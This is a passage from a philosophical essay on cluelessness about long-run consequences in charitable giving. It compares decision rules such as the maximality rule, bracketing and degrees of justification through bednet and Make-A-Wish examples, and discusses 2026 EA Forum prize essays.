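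Mogensen is not sure that a suitable third option exists. Many programmes that looked sensible have had no effect or made things worse, so a donor would need strong evidence that a family planning programme works and has no serious side effects. Awkwardly, the liberal rule also makes what you may choose depend on what else is available. In the example, you may choose Make-A-Wish over bednets if family planning is unavailable, and over family planning if bednets are unavailable, but not when both are available. And even if the rule excludes Make-A-Wish, it leaves the donor free to choose between bednets and family planning, which have opposite effects on population, so the donor learns very little about which cause does the most good.

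Mogensen has a further objection to the liberal rule, based on an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function makes both choices strictly better, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. Mogensen takes this to favour maximality, which allows the pattern. The objection seems weak, however, because each choice is between two options, and the liberal rule allows each choice when it is considered separately.

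Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist rankings are true, and he does not insist that the maximality rule is correct. He concludes only that he knows of no way to defend a decision theory that supports those rankings, gives the far future proper weight and does not understate our uncertainty. At one point he goes further, saying that because we cannot rule out the maximality rule, we should avoid conclusions inconsistent with it. This argument proves too much, because if we cannot rule out precise credences either, and they rank the malaria charity higher, then we should also avoid concluding that a gift to Make-A-Wish is permissible.

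### Projects aimed at the far future

Bednets affect the distant future only as a side effect, so projects that aim at it directly might do better. In a 2020 lecture, Greaves recommended such projects, such as attempts to reduce the risk of human extinction or of a permanent dystopia. Mogensen is sceptical, because nobody can observe whether these projects achieve their ultimate aims, and we have to rely on the kind of intuitive conjecture that has done badly wherever people could test it.

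In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend such projects with deliberately cautious estimates about artificial intelligence. They estimate that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, over the coming century. They also estimate that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would remove at least one per cent of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. If the future would contain 10²⁴ people without such a catastrophe, every $100 spent does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

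To make AI safety look worse than bednets, Greaves and MacAskill have to assume that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that spending $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. On these assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, while $100 spent on bednets, at $4,500 a life, saves about 0.02. They do not think that any reasonable representor contains a function with such a low figure for AI safety, though they concede that this is less clear than the claim that nobody could reasonably hold such a view as a precise credence. They conclude that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines their case.

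Greaves and MacAskill's example allows for a very small benefit from AI safety work, but the work might also do harm. Suppose that on one function in the representor, the billion dollars raises the risk by one in 100,000. On that function, every $100 means an expected loss of a trillion lives, so AI safety no longer beats bednets on every function. Greaves and MacAskill say elsewhere in the paper that it would be too pessimistic to think success no more likely than making matters worse. This may well be right as a best guess, but to rule out bednets under the maximality rule, it would have to be true on every function that a reasonable person could include.

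In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) gives reasons to doubt that efforts to prevent catastrophes make them less likely. Reducing stockpiles of nuclear weapons may weaken a country's ability to retaliate and tempt its enemies to strike first. Research on dangerous pathogens, done to prevent pandemics, may lead to a laboratory leak or help someone build a weapon. A developer that tries to make AI safer by staying ahead of less careful rivals may cause advanced AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Even drawing attention to a neglected danger may prompt malevolent people to exploit it.

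Friederich's longer example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by releasing particles that reflect sunlight. The research is supposed to show whether this is feasible, inform policymakers and lead to a working plan. But policymakers who believe they can cool the planet later may do less to cut emissions now, and the particles would also change rainfall. Each effect is fairly predictable on its own, but their combined result is not. A small trial might not settle the matter, because the trial itself could weaken the will to cut emissions.

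Friederich thinks that charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation are in a better position, since researchers can investigate their side effects one by one. GiveWell looked at whether free nets breed resistant mosquitoes, damage local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent tasks, and judged that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Life expectancy and child mortality have improved greatly since the 1960s, and the collapse predicted from overpopulation has not come. This evidence is useful for the next few decades, but it does not show whether a larger or smaller population would slightly raise the risk of extinction several centuries from now, and Mogensen's argument depends on effects of that kind.

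Some longtermists reply that certain events, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence that guarantees a flourishing civilisation, would fix the course of history, so we need not predict everything that comes after them. Kollin and colleagues answer that even if we know how good or bad these events would be, we may not know which present actions make them more likely.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

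The possible effects considered so far, good and bad, are ones that somebody has thought of. Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities that matter to a decision, and we often know that this is true of us. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages. The best thing this person could have done may have been to hasten the scientific and industrial revolutions, but they would not have thought of it. They might instead have supported the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence.

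Joe Roussos presented unawareness as a problem for longtermists in 2021. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops it as part of a broader argument with premises about expected value, best guesses, formal models and informal reasoning:

- To calculate an expected value, we need a value for every outcome, and we have none for outcomes that we have not conceived of or can describe only vaguely.
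- Our best guesses about a strategy's overall effects are not a reliable substitute, because the considerations that would decide the matter may be among those we have missed.
- Formal models can represent this ignorance, but if they do so faithfully they leave the strategies unranked.
- Informal reasoning does not fill the gap. A strategy that worked well for people in the past, for example, may not work in a very different future.

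If this argument is right, people who want the best overall consequences for everyone should suspend judgement about which strategy to prefer. The premise about best guesses is the easiest to dispute, since a guess can be unreliable and still somewhat better than chance. But a slight advantage over chance may not be enough to rank the strategies, just as ten extra years of life per child were not enough to settle the bednet case.

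The formal model extends imprecision from credences to values. We think about the future in broad hypotheses, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over", each of which covers many different worlds. Every hypothesis, including a "catch-all" for everything we have not thought of, therefore gets a range of values. One strategy is better than another only if it has higher expected value for every choice of precise values from these ranges.

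Suppose we give the catch-all a probability of 0.2. Funding a project is better than not funding it by 10 on average across the possibilities we know about. The average difference across the unknown possibilities could be anything from −100 to 100. The overall difference is 0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 times that unknown average, so it lies between −12 and 28. We can say that the project is worth funding only if we can rule out an unknown average below −40.

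We can't assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel the way the two stories about the future dictator did, because the reasons for expecting good effects don't match the reasons for expecting bad ones. The history of technology gives some reason to expect that unforeseen harms outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people who are biased against taking action may notice its dangers more readily than its benefits, in which case the effects they have missed would tend to be good. More generally, the possibilities we happen to have thought of are not a random sample of all the possibilities. These considerations point in different directions, and nothing shows that they have equal weight.

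Greaves and MacAskill accept that we are unaware of a great deal, but deny that this requires a different way of making decisions. They keep this answer in the version of their paper published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. They argue that failing to distinguish between finer possibilities is like lacking any other information, in that we might decide differently if we knew more, but can still decide rationally with what we know. They add that the best option may be one nobody has considered, but that this does not discredit our assessment of the options we have. This last point addresses unknown options, but not the unknown effects of familiar ones.

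Greaves and MacAskill recommend adding a catch-all to the model for possibilities that we have left out. Some philosophers think catch-all propositions are defective, but de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesians can use them. We still have to decide how probable the catch-all is and what it is worth. Kollin and colleagues see no principled way to choose a single probability, and think a wide range represents our ignorance better. Greaves and MacAskill believe their estimates remain reasonable after allowing for unawareness. In the example above, this means ruling out every figure below −40 for effects that nobody has yet imagined.

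## Ways of choosing when overall consequences cannot be compared

A donor who accepts these arguments still has to decide what to do with the money. Several philosophers have looked for ways to choose without an overall ranking, and others have tried to show that more options can be ranked than it seems.

### Simple procedures and good-enough results

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) address two problems. Cluelessness about long-run effects may leave us paralysed, and having to investigate these effects for every decision would demand far too much of us. Their solution relies on the distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what we choose, and procedural rationality, which concerns how we choose. A heuristic, such as "give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar over the next ten years", is a simple procedure that leaves out much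 of the available information. They argue that clueless people are often rational to decide in this way.

This seems right as advice for people with little time. But we usually trust a heuristic because it has worked before, and nobody has been able to check how well any heuristic works over thousands of years. DiGiovanni, in *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, raises this doubt about the observation that obeying common-sense morality often turns out unexpectedly well. That may well be true over a lifetime or within a country, but we need a further reason to expect it over the whole future. So a donor can use a heuristic to stop deliberating, but still won't know which gift does more good.

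Robust satisficing is a method for people who cannot assign reliable probabilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, assess it as a norm for users of Robust Decision-Making, a set of tools for policy analysis that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation.

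We can apply this method to the simplified donation case by treating each probability function as a circumstance. The wish charity had an expected value of 6, and the malaria charity had an expected value of 60 − 150*q*, where *q*, the probability of depletion, ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. If an expected value of zero is good enough, the wish charity meets the standard on every probability function, but the malaria charity meets it only if *q* is at most 0.4. If the standard is 10, the wish charity never meets it, while the malaria charity does if *q* is at most a third. So the method recommends the wish charity on the lower standard and the malaria charity on the higher one, and the donor's evidence doesn't determine which standard to use.

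Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two other challenges. Judging that one set of circumstances is "wider" than another may require weighing the circumstances, which could bring back the probabilities we were trying to avoid. It is also unclear why we should settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best option while taking robustness into account. Robust satisficing is most useful where analysts can list the circumstances that matter, which they cannot do when the worry is about possibilities nobody has thought of.

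In their paper on heuristics, Thorstad and Mogensen also criticise imprecise credences as a model of cluelessness, arguing that the rules for choosing with them are unsatisfactory, for example because they permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that a model of what we believe should not depend on whether we like the decision rules built on it. They keep imprecise credences and instead change how the consequences count.

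### Two kinds of bracketing

Bracketing is a proposal to set aside the consequences we are clueless about. It differs from giving less weight to later effects, because we can be more clueless about an early effect than about a late one.

Kollin and colleagues divide the world into "beneficiaries", which can be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. A comparison between two options is determinate for a beneficiary or group of beneficiaries if one option is at least as good for them as the other on every function in the representor. It is indeterminate if some functions favour one option and some favour the other.

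Bottom-up bracketing drops every beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate, adds up the value for the rest, and compares the totals. In the donation case, the malaria gift is better for the child at risk and the wish gift is better for the other child, whichever function we use. Which gift is better for the future depends on the function, so the future is dropped and the malaria gift has the higher total, 10 to 1.

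Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups for which the comparison is determinate. A group counts as largest if adding anyone else would make the comparison indeterminate. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. In the donation case, the only such group consists of the two children, so the malaria gift again ranks higher.

The numbers in the paper need a small correction to give this result. With *q* between 0.3 and 0.8, no function makes the malaria gift better for the future than the wish gift. By the paper's own definition, the comparison for the future is therefore determinate and favours wishes, and neither kind of bracketing ranks the two gifts. If the range starts at 0.1 instead, so that on some functions saving lives makes depletion less likely, the malaria gift wins as intended. Oddly, bracketing then requires a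 donor who thinks bednets are at best neutral for the future to count the future, but lets a donor who thinks they might also help it leave it out.

### Adding people up before or after

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because of a case in which you know nothing about whether some claim is true, so your credence in it spans the whole range from 0 to 1. Each entry lists the values for three people in order.

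| Option | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option A is worth 11 in total whether or not the claim is true, and option B is worth 20. But if *p* is the probability that the claim is true, A is better than B for the second person only when *p* is above 2/3, and for the third person only when *p* is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing drops both of them, leaving only the first person, who gets 1 from A and nothing from B. The method therefore chooses A, even though B is worth more in total.

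One might fix this case by using bottom-up bracketing only when the overall comparison is indeterminate. But if we add a fourth person whose prospects are so uncertain that they make the overall comparison indeterminate, bottom-up bracketing would apply and choose A, even though B is clearly better for the second and third people taken together.

Top-down bracketing gives the right answer in the original case, because the comparison is determinate for all three people as a group. It agrees with ordinary expected value whenever the functions agree about the overall consequences. But it has its own peculiarity, which appears if we add a fourth person who is a copy of the first. The first and second people, considered as a pair, favour A, and so do the other two, but all four together favour B, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues think this is the right result, because the second and third people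 provide a strong reason for B only when we consider them together.

The top-down version can also fail to rank the options. Suppose A benefits one person if a claim is true, B benefits another person equally if it is false, and you again know nothing about the claim. Each person forms a largest group, but A is better for the first and B for the second, so the options remain unranked.

### Going round in a circle

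Both versions have a more serious problem when there are three options. You again know nothing about the claim, and the entries now give the value for two people.

| Option | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

The comparison between A and B is indeterminate for the second person, so we leave them out and rank A above B because A is better for the first person. For the same reason, we rank B above C. But C is better than A for the second person on every function, and by more than enough to outweigh the first person's loss of 2, so we rank C above A. The rankings form a cycle because we leave out different people in different comparisons.

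Some philosophers think that "better than" cannot form a cycle because of what the words mean. Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can be a view about what to choose without being a view about what is better. When all three options are available, they suggest ruling out an option only if another beats both it and everything it beats. This rule permits A, B and C, but forbids a copy of A that is slightly worse for everyone.

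The danger comes when you face choices one after another. Suppose you hold A and are offered up to three trades in turn, first for A-minus, the slightly worse copy of A, then for B, then for C. Accepting any trade ends the sequence. You work backwards from the end. At the last step you would take C, since it ranks above A. At the second step you would therefore take B, since it ranks above C. So at the first step you are choosing between A-minus and B. You take A-minus, because it is better than B for the first person and the second person is left out of the comparison. You end up with A-minus, though you could have kept A by refusing every trade.

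Kollin and colleagues reply by adapting the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea of "wise choice". Before bracketing, you discard any plan that at some step requires a choice worse overall, on every function, than another workable plan. This rules out keeping A to the end, since C is better overall than A on every function, and it also rules out A-minus. You can still take B or wait for C, and bracketing then favours B. The functions disagree about whether B is better overall than A, so you have not given up anything for certain.

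The drawback of this reply is that at the first step you have to choose against bracketing, which on its own ranks A-minus above B. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think overall consequences should take precedence wherever we can compare them, which was also their reason for preferring the top-down version. They suspect that their rule still goes wrong in some cases about gathering information, because it may fail to recommend research that would let us count more people, even when that research seems clearly worthwhile.

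### Ignoring an effect and judging it neutral

We usually know less about an action's distant effects than about its early ones, so bracketing mostly leaves out the far future. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. In their view, imprecise credences stop longtermism from guiding action, and bracketing then gives the donor a reason to base the choice on the immediate effects instead.

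But ignoring an effect is different from judging it neutral. If the distant effects of two options were exactly tied, a small near-term advantage would decide between them. That advantage need not decide the choice for a donor who is clueless about how the distant effects compare. Brian Hedden uses this difference to argue against principles that support bottom-up bracketing. If the reasons concerning one person are not exactly tied, adding a reason that concerns someone else need not decide the choice.

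Kollin and colleagues say that Hedden's argument assumes a view of how reasons combine that is incompatible with their theory. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to have refuted bracketing. But their positive case for bracketing is mainly that it agrees with common sense in cases of cluelessness, which will not satisfy a donor who doubts whether common sense can be trusted there. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had earlier written of still caring about the effects that bracketing leaves out.

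### Does anyone object?

Some of these questions came up again in August 2026, when the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness for its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) counted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper. They awarded three smaller prizes but withheld one worth up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

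In *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), one of the winners, writing under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so we should ask what each person's prospects favour before we add anything up. In the case with totals of 11 and 20, the first person would object to B, and given your credences, neither of the others has a reason to prefer one option. Nobody objects to A, so on this view we should choose A, even though its total is lower.

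The essay supports this with an example from Shelly Kagan. Imagine infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of well-being, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at each level, so the overall pattern is the same. The change is obviously an improvement, but we can see this only by comparing how each person fares. The example is a good reason to keep information about individuals. It gives less support for ignoring people whose prospects are indeterminate, since everyone's prospects clearly improve in Kagan's case.

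It is also doubtful that nobody objects to A. On every probability function, at least one of the second and third people does better under B, and the two of them together gain 10. We fail to find an objector only because who does better differs from one function to another. One of the judges made a related point by giving the name "Twiggy" to whoever would get 20 under B. Twiggy would get nothing under A whether the claim is true or false, so if Twiggy counts as a person, somebody does object.

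Impartial Partially also answers the worry about ignoring effects. Suppose an act saves a life and has an exactly even chance of causing a vast benefit or an equally vast harm in the long run. We would perform it without feeling that the distant effects weakened our reason to save the life, so it is unclear why they should weaken it when the probabilities are indeterminate. DiGiovanni replied that saving the life may be the only reason that favours either option, but this would not show that a verdict based on bracketing deserves as much weight in our decisions as one based on expected value. DiGiovanni doubts that it does.

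Clifton found the defence compelling but doubted that it would guide action, because some people will exist only if we choose a particular option. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if we do A and will never exist if we do B. If we treat non-existence as a well-being level of zero, A is better for Alice, so we have to count her. Vast numbers of possible people like her will count in favour of each option, and the total is likely to be indeterminate again. If we say instead that non-existence has no level of well-being, we can leave Alice out, but then we seem to have no reason to avoid creating someone who would suffer terribly.

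Impartial Partially holds that the prospect of terrible suffering gives us a reason of uncertain strength, and accepts that either option may then be permissible. We could avoid the problem by comparing regions of space and time instead of people but, as Clifton had already pointed out, regions do not seem to matter morally. Another judge was moved somewhat towards the bottom-up version but was also pessimistic. Bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we do not know how the two groups compare.

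### Degrees of justification

The other two prize essays look for guidance without leaving anyone out of consideration. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the maximality rule gives too much power to a single dissenting function. Suppose a group of people face lifelong torture, and you can either do nothing or act in a way whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The rule gives you no preference for acting. But if slight new evidence removed the extra nanosecond from that range, the rule would suddenly require you to act. This is hard to believe, especially when we cannot say exactly where the range ends.

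Vinding suggests that one option can be better justified than another to some degree. In one illustration, this degree is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values, divided by the sum of half the width of each range. If A ranges from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5 and each half-width is 50.5, so A is favoured to degree 99/101, or about 0.98. If one option is better on every probability function, it is fully preferred, as it is under the maximality rule.

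With the corrected range for *q*, the value of the malaria gift in the donation case ranges from −60 to 45, with a midpoint of −7.5, and the wish gift is worth exactly 6. The formula therefore favours the wish gift to degree 0.26. If the upper limit on *q* were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the malaria gift's lowest value would be −30, and the formula would favour the malaria gift to degree 0.04. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about real charities, but the example shows that the result can reverse when we change one end of the range, and the ends are the parts we know least about.

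DiGiovanni addresses this weakness in a reply as a judge, arguing that once we allow for unawareness, the ends may be too vague for us to tell whether the degree is positive or negative. Vinding thinks we can sometimes tell, and recommends researching how to compare strategies, as well as building up money and skilled people who can act on what we learn later. These resources are useful for many purposes, including ones we have not thought of. DiGiovanni answers that building them up also has large side effects, which are no easier to assess than those of bednets.

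Another judge objected that the midpoint formula can reverse its ranking of two options when we add the same background consequences to both. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions. A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B has 0, 0, 0 and −2, so A has the higher midpoint. If we add background consequences with values of −1, −1, 1 and 1, which the choice does not affect, A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0 and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1, so B has the higher midpoint. Vinding points out that this can happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking, and suggests that it may reflect a real disagreement about what the comparison should measure. But it is strange for events we cannot influence to decide which charity we should support. Vinding does not insist on this formula, and a better one might avoid the problem.

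### Third options and coin tosses

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026) presents a problem case for the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability function in your set. Suppose these functions give a claim probabilities ranging from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. The first bet saves less than one life in expectation on some functions, and the second does so on others, so neither bet beats the certain option on every function. The maximality rule therefore permits you to save just one person. Thornley finds this implausible, because on every function at least one of the bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation.

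Now suppose you can also toss a fair coin, taking the first bet if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails. If the probability of the claim is *p*, this is worth half of 100*p* plus half of 100(1 − *p*), which is 50 lives whatever *p* is. The coin toss beats the certain option on every probability function, so even the maximality rule now forbids saving just one person.

More generally, under certain mathematical conditions, if an action does not have the highest expected value on any function, some lottery over the other actions has a higher expected value on all of them. So if any such action exists, we can prefer something else to it on impartial grounds, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion. Thornley's example is giving $5 to Make-A-Wish. It is hard to see how anyone could conclude, just by reflecting on their present evidence, that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01.

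A commenter found a gap in this test. The theorem applies only to actions that are worse than some alternative on every function, and $5 may be no better than $4.99 without being worse. For example, an option that saves 50 lives for certain is never better than both bets, but it ties with them when *p* is 1/2, and no lottery over them beats it on every function. Thornley conceded the point. We would instead have to ask whether reflection could lead us to judge that $5 is at least as good as every other available action. Thornley still thinks the answer is no, but admits that this is much harder to check.

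Clifton also doubts that we can tell which actions are best on some function, and thinks that being best on one function is weak support for an action that may be terrible on others. The preference for the coin toss is also puzzling. You prefer tossing the coin to saving one person for certain, but once it lands, you hold one of the two bets and no longer prefer what you have to saving one person. Thornley agrees that this is odd, but replies that avoiding it means giving up a plausible principle, such as that we may prefer an option that is better on every function.

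Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on some function, rather than tossing a coin. The easiest way to find one is to name the probabilities you would give if forced to, then maximise expected value. This advice can rule out some poor choices when there are many options. But when the donor has only two gifts to choose from and each is best on some function, both remain permissible. If the donor decides by naming a number, the choice between bednets and keeping the money may again depend on whether that number is 0.46 or 0.48.
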